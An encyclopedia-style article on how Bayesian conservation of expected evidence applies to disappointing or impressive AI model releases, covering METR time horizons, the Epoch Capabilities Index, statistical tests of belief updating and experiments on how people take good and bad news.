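# Disappointing AI releases and missing breakthroughs as evidence about AI progress

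## The rule that expected evidence must balance

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies release new models several times a year, and forecasters treat each one as evidence of how fast AI is advancing. When a model does better than they expected, they usually predict faster progress. Other models do worse than expected, and some expected models and discoveries never appear. Under probability theory, if an impressive release would raise a forecaster's estimate of the pace of AI, the lack of one must lower it, though perhaps only by a little.

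A release is disappointing when it falls below what a particular observer had forecast. A model that falls short of its publicity may still exceed a cautious observer's forecast, so the same launch can count as slow progress for one person and fast progress for another without either making a mistake.

### Priors, posteriors and likelihood ratios

The rule comes from the Bayesian approach to probability, in which a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something. Philosophers call these strengths degrees of belief, or credences (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

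Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her neighbour is at home. This is her prior probability. She then looks out of the window and sees his car in the drive. From experience, she reckons the car is there 90% of the time when he is in and 30% of the time when he is out, since he sometimes takes the bus. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, so here it is 90/30, or 3. She multiplies her prior odds by this ratio, which turns odds of 1 to 1 into 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. This is her posterior probability, and the change from 50% to 75% is an update.

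An empty drive is also an observation, with a likelihood ratio of 10/70, or one seventh. It would lower her odds to 1 to 7 and her probability to 12.5%. A ratio above 1 raises a belief, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged, however striking the observation.

Before she looks, she should assign a 60% probability to seeing the car (the average of 90% and 30%, because she thinks the two cases are equally likely). The average of her possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%, which is her prior.

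### The theorem and its proof

The sum comes out that way whatever numbers she starts from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, named the result in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007): the average of one's possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, equals one's present probability. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the observation and P(H|E) for the probability of H given E. Then the theorem is

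P(H) = P(H|E) P(E) + P(H|not E) P(not E)

and the proof takes two lines:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H|E) P(E) + P(H|not E) P(not E)

The first line holds because E either happens or does not, so the two cases cover every way H can be true. The second line expands each joint probability using the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) = P(H|E) P(E).

What this implies about absent evidence follows by subtracting P(H) from both sides. Since P(E) and P(not E) add up to 1, the result is

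0 = [P(H|E) − P(H)] P(E) + [P(H|not E) − P(H)] P(not E)

Each bracket is a change in belief. If someone is unsure whether E will happen, P(E) and P(not E) are both above zero, so if the first bracket is positive, the second must be negative. This means that if seeing E would raise a belief, not seeing it must lower that belief. The two changes need not be equal in size. In the neighbour's case, a 25-point rise with a probability of 0.6 offsets a 37.5-point fall with a probability of 0.4.

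*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives the practical corollary that anyone who can predict which way her estimate will move should move it now.

"Not E" covers every outcome other than E, and the theorem gives the direction of the change in probability only for all those outcomes taken together. For example, an empty drive lowers the probability that the neighbour is in, but an empty drive with the kitchen light on might raise it.

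Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with the witch trials. Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described the accusers' reasoning in his 1631 book *Cautio Criminalis*. They treated a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, since witches take care to seem virtuous. Fear in prison proved guilt, and so did calm, because witches put on a brave face. If a woman ran from the accusation she was guilty, and if she stayed, the devil had held her back. Anyone who followed a single case would have seen only one side of each pair, but Spee had heard many confessions and could see both.

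The accusers put both P(guilty|ran) and P(guilty|stayed) above P(guilty). This is inconsistent, because P(guilty) is a weighted average of the other two and cannot be lower than both. Either one of the behaviours should have counted in the woman's favour, or neither was evidence about her guilt and the court should not have become more confident. Yudkowsky thinks this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment. An AI forecaster would make the same error by treating a strong release as evidence of fast progress and a weak one as evidence that the company is holding back something even better.

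The mathematics is older than Yudkowsky's name for it. Statisticians call it the law of total expectation, or of iterated expectations, which says that averaging a quantity's conditional averages gives its overall average. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related rule, the reflection principle, which says that a person who supposes she will hold a certain probability tomorrow should, on that supposition, hold it today. As Spohn (2023) notes, this principle holds only under restrictions. For instance, someone who expects to be drunk tomorrow has no reason to defer to the opinion she will hold then. The theorem has a similar condition, since it assumes a person will respond to the evidence according to her present probabilities.

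### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. Developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection of examples. Later training turns this predictor into a usable assistant, partly by steering it towards answers that people have written or preferred. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts at a task. This can produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Later training can bring a large gain even when a larger pre-training run brings a small one, so poor results at one stage are only partial evidence about overall progress.

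### METR's time horizon

An observer needs a scale to call a release better or worse than forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

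A two-hour horizon thus describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with this horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third.

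The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend on a larger set of 228 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the upward trend. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Its estimate for the same GPT-5 model rose from 138 minutes to 214, mainly because the task set changed, though new testing software and random noise also contributed. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. A 10% or 20% difference in horizon between two releases therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for most questions about the pace of AI.

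The suite also ran out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those; the times for the rest were estimates. From May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that suite. In November it published a new edition, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new edition includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports, second-hand from The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks of about a working week and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

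How well the measure applies to ordinary work is disputed. The tasks behind the trend come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. Newsroom America notes that automatic scoring is also why reinforcement learning has brought gains in coding and mathematics, and that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on the company's own research, estimates that its agents completed 46% of tasks worth two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23% in March. The rise was quick, but these tasks are far shorter than a working week. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares task lengths at 80% success and finds that extrapolations of METR's measure exceed the figures from inside OpenAI and Google by factors of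 33 and 41.

Part of this gap comes from how the horizon is defined. METR times people who are new to the task, while staff who know the project work up to ten times faster, on the estimate that Naam cites. A factor of ten is still well short of 33, so the horizon is safer for comparing models on similar tasks than for estimating how much work a company can hand over.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

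Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, takes a broader sample. It points out that benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, 41 in Epoch AI's account of June 2026, into a single score. It links the benchmarks through models that have been tested on more than one. If a model scores 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another, its results help to show how much harder the second one is. A newer model tested only on the hard benchmark can then be compared with an older model tested only on the easy one.

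The statistical model resembles those that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which is how sharply scores rise as capability grows. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI scaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

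An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, and it can shift slightly when new results arrive, even if nobody has retested the model. Developers can inflate their models' scores by tuning them to well-known benchmarks. Some scores come from developers' own reports, which Epoch tries to balance with its own tests and independent leaderboards. A highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its field.

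Epoch treats the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that, unlike the Celsius scale for heat, no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. If he is right, whether a jump is smaller than the last one depends partly on the chosen scale. An observer can still compare a release with a forecast made on the same scale before the release.

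### Dates

- November 2024: The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters report that leading AI companies are getting smaller gains from new models than they had hoped.
- 20 December 2024: OpenAI announces o3, a reasoning model, which it releases on 16 April 2025.
- 27 February 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-4.5.
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5.
- 24 November 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5.
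- 3 September 2026: OpenAI begins to roll out GPT-6 Astra.

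## What the rule requires after a disappointing release

A forecaster is waiting for a leading company's next model. She thinks there is a 25% chance that AI progress is fast, meaning clearly faster than the recent trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Before the release, she sorts the possible results into a large jump, a result on the trend and a result below it. She writes down how probable each would be if progress is fast and if it is not. The rest of the table follows from those figures.

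| Result | Probability if progress is fast | Probability if it is not | Overall probability | Her estimate afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large jump | 40% | 5% | 13.75% | 73% | +48 points |
| On trend | 50% | 60% | 57.5% | 22% | −3 points |
| Below trend | 10% | 35% | 28.75% | 9% | −16 points |

Take the large jump. The probability that progress is fast and the jump happens is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. The probability that progress is not fast and the jump happens anyway is 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375. A jump therefore has an overall probability of 0.1375, and if she sees one, the chance that progress is fast becomes 0.10/0.1375, or about 73%. The weighted average of her three possible later estimates is

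0.1375 × 72.7% + 0.575 × 21.7% + 0.2875 × 8.7% ≈ 25%

which is her present estimate, as the theorem requires.

Even an on-trend result lowers her estimate, because it is slightly more likely if progress is not fast. She therefore has an 86% chance of lowering her estimate after the release. This does not make her biased against AI, because the possible rise is large enough to offset the smaller falls. Weighted by probability, a jump adds 6.6 points to her average later estimate, while on-trend and below-trend results subtract 1.9 and 4.7.

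Now suppose she would raise her estimate to 73% after a jump but keep it at 25% after anything else. Her later estimate would then average about 32%, so she would hold an estimate of 25% while expecting to hold a higher one. Even if she notices only whether a jump happens, she must lower her estimate to 17% when one doesn't.

She might reply that a weak release is poor evidence, since a company making fast progress may keep its best model to itself. That could be true, but then she has to change the table. Suppose she decides that a below-trend result is equally likely, at 35%, whether or not progress is fast, and compensates by cutting the fast-progress probabilities of a large jump to 25% and of an on-trend result to 40%. A weak release now leaves her probability of fast progress at 25%, but a large jump raises it only to 62.5%, and an on-trend result lowers it to 18%. In *Conservation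 of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky calls this a zero-sum game, because anyone who weakens the evidence against a belief also weakens the evidence for it.

### The observer's forecast and the company's publicity

The table does not include the company's promises, which matter only if they changed what the forecaster expected. If she believed them, she should have raised her estimate when she heard them, and a weak release would then reverse some or all of that increase. If she thought the company would have made the same promises no matter what it had built, they had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed her estimate. The broken promise may be evidence about the company's honesty, but it adds nothing to what the model's results show about the pace of AI.

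A launch event needs similar treatment, since the company chooses what to demonstrate. Abram Demski's essay *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* recommends working out how convincing a one-sided case should look given the selection of evidence, then updating on the difference between that and how convincing it does look. A polished demonstration can therefore lower a forecaster's estimate if she expected a better demonstration. Demski once thought he should ignore one-sided evidence, but he now rejects this, partly because it would mean ignoring a valid mathematical proof whenever its author had looked only for proofs and never for counterexamples.

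Two people can also update in opposite directions on the same release. If they consider only two hypotheses and agree on the likelihoods, they must update in the same direction whatever their priors, because they have the same likelihood ratio. With three or more hypotheses, they can agree on every likelihood and still update in opposite directions because their priors differ.

Suppose that the best ECI score is rising by 5, 15 or 25 points a year. Ana gives these rates probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, so her average forecast is 20 points a year. Ben gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, so his is 10. Both think that a release in line with 15 points a year has a 60% probability if the true rate is 15, and 20% if it is 5 or 25. When such a release comes, Ana's probabilities become about 6%, 56% and 38%, and her forecast falls to 18. Ben's become 38%, 56% and 6%, and his forecast rises to 12. Both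 have followed the rule, although the release disappointed Ana and impressed Ben, and their forecasts are now about 6 points apart instead of 10.

People who see the same evidence can also move further apart if they disagree about what their hypotheses predict. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* discusses a narrative in which recent AI developments should move any good Bayesian, including Yudkowsky, in one clear direction. Whether they should depends on how likely each person's theory made those developments. If one forecaster thinks a weak public model signals technical trouble and another thinks the company is saving its computers for research, the same test results can push their views further apart. They then disagree about how companies behave, and evidence on that question could settle the dispute.

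### Runs of updates in one direction

An outsider rarely has a table like the forecaster's and may know only that a commentator raised his estimate after each of the last four releases. This does not prove that his beliefs are incoherent. If the forecaster with the 25% estimate keeps the same likelihoods, and releases are related only through the pace of progress, she has about a 70% chance of lowering her estimate three times in a row. Similarly, a commentator who thinks a severe setback is possible but improbable will often raise his estimate slightly several times in a row.

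In *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023), Gregory Lewis explains why such runs are common. His example is a forecaster who, months before the 2022 French presidential election, gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning. Because she thinks Macron will probably win, she thinks the next news will probably favour him. Good news might move her to 63% and bad news to 54%. These changes balance if good news is twice as likely as bad. She can therefore predict that her estimate will probably rise, even though its average change is zero.

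A person's beliefs are incoherent if they can predict how those beliefs will change on average, with each possible change weighted by its size and likelihood. Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to AI releases in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), more than two years before GPT-5 came out. He argued that people who gave a low probability to a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) should not be able to predict that GPT-5 would make them much more worried.

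Carlsmith also gives limits that people can check against their own expectations. A person should not think it more than 50% likely that her probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If her present probability is p and the chance that it will double is q, then the average of her later probabilities is at least 2p × q. Since that average must equal p, q cannot be more than one half.

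Carlsmith thinks that people should usually expect to move towards what they now believe, so a sceptic who keeps growing more worried has reason to be suspicious of her reasoning. He allows an exception for a small risk that depends on something likely. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that advanced AI will arrive by a certain date, and a 5% chance of a catastrophe if it does. Her estimate of the overall risk is 4%. It will probably rise to 5% when the AI arrives, and this is coherent because it would fall to zero if the AI didn't arrive by that date.

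The most direct check is therefore to ask people in advance what they expect to believe after the next release. Past estimates alone support much weaker conclusions. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes a proof by Molavi (2025) about people who may have a wrong model of what their evidence means. Suppose an outsider knows how often such a person arrived at each later belief. Even then, the average of those beliefs is inconsistent with Bayesian updating only if it gives some probability to a possibility that the person had ruled out completely. A commentator who began with too low an estimate of the pace of AI could raise it after every release while updating correctly each time, given his own model of the evidence. The drift would show that he had been wrong, but he would be incoherent only if he could have predicted it.

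A further exception involves people who cannot always tell what their evidence is. *Updating for Externalists* reports Salow's argument that such people, if they follow the standard Bayesian rule, could design experiments guaranteed to raise their confidence in a claim whether or not it is true. This is a minor worry for published benchmark scores, since a forecaster usually knows which scores she has read.

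### Augenblick and Rabin's test

Economists have a statistical test of belief updating that does not require an outsider to know what the evidence was or what it meant. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) compare how much a person changes her mind with how much more certain she becomes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), where π is her probability, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero when she is sure either way. For a Bayesian whose prior and likelihoods are correct, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty over any period.

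Their simplest example uses two fair coins tossed one after the other. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to zero and stays there, for a total movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50%, which also adds 1/16. The second toss then moves it to zero or 100%, which adds 0.5², or 1/4, for a total of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

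The equality also holds for the forecaster in the first table, whose expected movement and expected reduction in uncertainty are both about 0.04 for one release. It holds in general because, if π′ is the next probability, the difference between the movement and the reduction in uncertainty for a single step is

(2π − 1)(π − π′)

The average of π′ is π, so the average of this product is zero.

The formula also shows what kind of error the test can find. Movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty when beliefs tend to drift back towards 50%. The forecaster who goes up after a jump and never comes down has an estimate that drifts upwards by 6.6 points on average. At 25%, that drift is towards the middle, and the formula gives an excess of 0.033. At 75%, the same drift would be away from the middle, and the result would be −0.033. At 50% it would be zero. An outsider who pooled records from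 optimists and pessimists could find that their errors cancelled out.

Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests should be better at finding drift towards one particular answer. A simple one checks whether the average change in belief is zero. In one of their simulations, a person updates correctly but starts at 60% when the right prior is 50%. With 100 series of beliefs, the simple check found the problem 52% of the time, and their test only 6%. For people who overreact to all evidence, the simple check found the problem 3% of the time and their test 62%. So an outsider who suspects that people respond to impressive releases and ignore disappointing ones should look at the average change first. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) runs both kinds of test on the same data, the beliefs that AI agents report.

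One person's record of AI forecasts is usually too short for this test. For a single question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian's total movement will exceed about 2.07 no more than 5% of the time. Someone who swung between 40% and 60% after every release would need more than fifty swings to pass that limit. Augenblick and Rabin think the true limit is nearer 1.31, but passing that would still take more than thirty swings. When they average over many questions, they advise using the test only if the total movement is at least 3. A coherent forecaster who starts each question at 25% has an expected movement of 0.1875 per question, so she would need about 16 separate questions to reach 3, each followed until its answer is known. Hundreds of people forecasting the same question can't fully replace separate questions, because they all react to the same news.

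An outsider can never reject a single record for having too little movement, which seriously limits their ability to detect people who ignore bad news. Augenblick and Rabin describe a candidate who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If he has a 10% chance of a gaffe on each of the last five days, an observer should start by putting his chance of winning at 59%, then raise it to 66%, 73%, 81%, 90% and 100% as the days pass without one. She is right to become certain in small steps that all go the same way. A person who never hears some of the evidence can also pass the test, because her beliefs are still right for the evidence she has.

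The test also needs probabilities, but many public AI forecasts are dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that we can't call any series of a person's average forecasts improbable unless we know how uncertain she is about the quantity. A forecast that moves from 2035 to 2030 and back may be erratic or reasonable, depending on how wide a range of years the forecaster had in mind. Careless reporting can also add movement. If someone's belief is 50% but the figures she reports vary by up to ten points either way, they can show about 8% more movement than her beliefs.

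Frequent changes of mind are not suspicious in themselves. Thomas Kwa argues in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that a rational person could change her probability of an AI catastrophe by one point in most weeks. This is plausible because a one-point change has a movement of only 0.0001 on Augenblick and Rabin's measure, so someone who starts at 50% and always moves by one point can expect to change her mind 2,500 times before the question is settled. Kwa advises against making such changes on purpose and notes that people tend to update in larger steps.

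When Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 people forecasting geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement in their forecasts than the reduction in uncertainty justified. This is evidence of faulty updating, but it does not show that good and bad news had different effects. In a later experiment, reported in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people respond too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. They found the same pattern in betting and financial markets. In the first table, the on-trend result is weak evidence against fast progress and the jump is strong evidence for it. People who made this error would lower their estimates of the chance of fast progress too much after ordinary releases and raise them too little after impressive ones.

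### Hypotheses that nobody listed

All of this assumes that the forecaster knew her hypotheses before the release, but people often think of an explanation only after they see the result. *update more slowly* objects that a Bayesian who spreads her belief over several hypotheses still assumes that the correct one is among them. It adds that the first explanations to come to mind are often the lazy ones, and recommends taking time to think before drawing a conclusion.

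A disappointing AI release can have several explanations. The company may have reached a technical limit, or it may have chosen to build a small, cheap model. Suppose the forecaster had divided her below-trend result in this way:

| Reason for the below-trend result | Probability if progress is fast | Probability if it is not | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | 2% | 28% | 2% |
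| Small model by choice | 8% | 7% | 28% |

The two rows add up to the 10% and 35% in the original table. If she learns only that the model is below trend, she should still lower her estimate to 9%. If she then learns that the company aimed for a small model, she should raise it to 28%, slightly above her original 25%. This explanation can raise her estimate that much only because the other explanation would have lowered it almost to zero.

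She may not have thought to divide the result in advance. Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that the usual Bayesian rule is too rigid for cases where people learn that something is true and also change their minds about how it came to be true. He proposes a more general rule that allows for both. On his account, two people who learn that a model is below trend may be right to update differently if they learn it in different ways.

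This answers part of the objection, but it also makes it easier to make excuses. A person who looks for new explanations only when she is disappointed will keep finding reasons not to lower her estimate, and each reason may be sensible on its own. To avoid this bias, she has to search equally hard after a success. A large jump might come from test questions that leaked into the training data, or from a company spending far more than usual on a single model. She can also ask how probable she would have found each new explanation the day before the release. This is harder than writing the table in advance, because she now knows which answer she would like.

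### Forecasters who state no likelihoods

Few people write down likelihoods, and some critics doubt that the numbers would mean much. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything in the past that nobody can estimate its odds by induction. The article rejects animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as guides because neither bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

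The criticism is weaker for forecasts about the next model release, because METR and Epoch AI have measured many of the dozens of past releases on common scales, and a forecaster can count how often a new model landed well above or below the trend. It is stronger when someone draws a conclusion about the distant future from one release. But the rule only requires a person's estimates to agree with one another, so it applies even to someone whose probabilities are all badly wrong.

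People can also have good reasons that they cannot put into words. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Demski warns against assuming that a claim is wrong because the person making it cannot defend it when asked. An engineer who has worked with many models may notice that a new one is weak before she can say why. Demski adds that listeners don't have to take every such claim seriously, and that trusting these claims makes most sense where people trust one another's judgement.

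To know which way to update, a forecaster needs to judge only whether a weak release is more probable when progress is slow or when it is fast. Zhao's *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* develops formal rules for people who receive only comparisons of this kind, such as "event A is at least as likely as event B". Its main axiom is that the order of the information should not matter when the pieces neither reinforce nor contradict each other. Order doesn't matter in the first table either, if the releases are independent given the pace of progress. A weak release and a large jump, in either order, take the forecaster from 25% to 43%.

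An interviewer can also test the size of a forecaster's updates without asking for likelihoods, using only the forecaster's present estimate, the chance of an impressive release and the estimate that would follow one. Suppose a commentator gives fast progress a 20% chance, and sees a 10% chance that the next model will impress him enough to raise his estimate to 60%. The impressive case contributes 6 points to his average, so the other 14 must come from the remaining 90% of cases, where his estimate must average 14/0.9, or just under 16%. If he expects to stay at 20% when the model fails to impress him, at least one of his three numbers is wrong.

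## Experiments on how people take good and bad news

A forecaster who raises her estimate after an impressive release but leaves it unchanged after a weak one may be giving more weight to the news she likes. Psychologists and economists call this asymmetric updating.

Bias in how people take good and bad news is hard to detect outside a laboratory. In a 1981 survey, 88% of American drivers considered themselves safer than the median driver. Careful Bayesians could give similar answers without being vain. Suppose half of all drivers are safe and never have accidents, and 40% of the unsafe drivers have had one. A driver with a clean record should put her chance of being safe at 50/80, or 62.5%. Since 80% of drivers have clean records, 80% would be right to think they are probably in the safe half. Experimenters therefore choose the evidence themselves, so that they can calculate what a Bayesian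 would conclude from it.

### Feedback about intelligence and looks

In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues gave 656 undergraduates an IQ test and asked them to estimate the probability that they had scored in the top half. The students received several reports on whether they had, and knew that each report was right three times in four. A favourable report therefore had a likelihood ratio of 3 and an unfavourable one a ratio of 1/3, so a student who started at 50% should have moved to 75% or 25% after one report.

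According to the published version of *Managing Self-Confidence*, the students changed their beliefs too little after both favourable and unfavourable reports, but they gave substantially more weight to the favourable ones. Both biases were much weaker when some of the same students updated beliefs on behalf of a robot in a control experiment. The arithmetic was the same, so poor arithmetic alone cannot explain the extra weight they gave to favourable reports.

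Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, studied beliefs about beauty as well as intelligence. After good news, people's updates came fairly close to Bayes' rule. After bad news, people largely ignored how strong the evidence was, their updates were much harder to predict, and they were reluctant to learn more. When the subject was neutral, the direction of the news made no difference. However, the asymmetry in updating appeared for beauty and not for intelligence, the trait for which Möbius and colleagues had found it.

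### Personal risks

In the best-known experiment, described in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people to estimate their chances of experiencing 80 unpleasant events, including robbery and Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, participants saw the average probability for people in similar circumstances. An average of 30% for cancer was good news for someone who had estimated 40% and bad news for someone who had estimated 10%. In a second session, participants estimated all 80 chances again.

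Fifteen of the 19 participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news. Sharot, Korn and Dolan also measured how closely the size of each revision followed the gap between the first estimate and the published average. The regression coefficient averaged 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad news, and it was higher for good news in every participant. People remembered the unwelcome figures as well as the welcome ones, so forgetting does not explain the difference. A dislike of high numbers does not explain it either, because on half of the trials participants estimated their chance of avoiding the event.

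Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argue in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that the pattern is a statistical artefact. The published figure is an average, but participants estimate their own risk and may have good reasons to think they differ from the average, so sound reasoning can look like optimism.

Suppose the true average risk of an illness is 30%. Clara thinks the average is 40%, and her family history triples her odds, so she puts her own risk at 67%. Dina thinks the average is 20%, and her family history divides her odds by three, so she puts her own risk at 8%. Both then learn the true average, which is 10 points from what each had thought, and update their own risk using Bayes' rule.

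| | Her guess at the average | Her own risk before | Her own risk after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara (good news) | 40% | 66.7% | 56.3% | −10.4 points |
| Dina (bad news) | 20% | 7.7% | 12.5% | +4.8 points |

Clara moves more than twice as far as Dina, although neither is biased. This is partly because her first estimate was further from the published 30%, but she also closes more of the gap, 28% against Dina's 22%, because the same change in odds moves a percentage less near zero than near the middle of the scale. People who receive bad news about a fairly rare event are by definition those who started low, so the same update changes their estimates by fewer percentage points.

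Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* points out that this explanation predicts the opposite result when the event is rare but pleasant. People who started low then receive good news, so the same calculation should make people look pessimistic. Shah and colleagues report finding this pattern. Across five experiments and several methods of analysis, they found no evidence of optimistic updating. They also caution that every available method, including their own, has important weaknesses.

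Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied to the critics in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. They applied the critics' Bayesian analysis to earlier data and found that people were closer to Bayes' rule after good news than after bad. They attribute the reversal for pleasant events to two faults in the critics' method, and when they avoided those faults, they found optimism for both pleasant and unpleasant events. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failed replication of an earlier finding that the asymmetry appears even for events people have no feelings about. This counts against the artefact explanation, because a fault in the arithmetic should affect neutral events too.

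In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, healthy participants revised their estimates for unpleasant events by an average of 12.5 points after good news and 8.0 after bad. For pleasant events, the average was 7.8 points after either kind of news. This result fits neither side well, because Shah and colleagues would expect apparent pessimism for pleasant events and Garrett and Sharot would expect optimism. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* compares people with a Bayesian standard and finds that updating too little is widespread. The coefficients of 0.72 and 0.33 are therefore a poor guide to the size of any bias.

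The dispute concerns people's estimates of their own futures. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) asked about risks in the population as a whole. People again updated asymmetrically, but this time their prior beliefs could explain it. This result is more relevant to forecasts of AI progress, which are also about the world rather than the forecaster. Although Garrett and Sharot defend the optimism bias, they did not find clear evidence of it in these population estimates.

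### Dice, urns and money

Economists have tried to remove these difficulties by asking about events with known probabilities and paying people for accurate answers. Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, recruited 326 people at New York University. Each participant considered four events: two rolls of virtual dice, whether they had correctly guessed a past day's temperature, and whether they (or, for some participants, a randomly chosen partner) had scored in the top 15% on a quiz. They received three reports about each event, each with a two-thirds chance of being true. A random draw decided whether they could win $80 if the event had happened, which turned some neutral reports into good or bad news.

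Coutts gave each kind of report a weight, where 1 means that people respond exactly as Bayes' rule requires. When people had money or pride at stake, the weight was 0.59 for reports that the event had happened and 0.78 for reports that it had not. Under Bayes' rule, someone who started at 50% would move 16.7 points either way. With these weights, they would rise by about 10 points after good news and fall by about 13 after bad news.

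This is the opposite of what Möbius and colleagues found, although Coutts used a very similar method. The asymmetry also seems unrelated to what people wanted. When they had no stake, the weights were 0.58 and 0.81, and the difference between the two settings could easily have been due to chance. The asymmetry depended partly on the sequence of reports, and people who had received more negative reports gave negative ones even more weight. Because Coutts had chosen improbable events, 63% of all reports were negative. The asymmetry was just as strong for dice as for the quiz, so it doesn't seem to come from people judging themselves harshly.

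In *Belief updating*, Barron controlled people's starting beliefs as well, by telling 222 participants in London and Berlin the probability that a computer had chosen one urn rather than another. One urn held five blue balls and three red, and the other held the reverse. Participants then saw five draws, and some stood to receive £10 if the computer had chosen the mostly blue urn and 10p if it had not. A blue ball was good news for them and neutral for everyone else, but its likelihood ratio was 5/3 for both groups.

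The money made no detectable difference. Barron compared people who started from equivalent positions and saw equally informative balls, and none of his 45 comparisons was significant at the 5% level. With that many tests, chance alone would usually produce one or two significant results. He also found no sizeable group of optimists whose errors pessimists might have cancelled out.

Barron counts three economics papers in which people respond more to good news, three in which they respond more to bad news, and five, including his own, with no asymmetry that preferences could explain. Most psychologists, however, think that people respond more to good news. Barron considers several explanations for the conflict, including how much participants knew at the start and whether the question was about themselves, but none accounts for all the results. Studies in which only money is at stake generally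 don't find a stronger response to good news, while studies of people's opinions of themselves have mixed results.

### Weak and strong evidence

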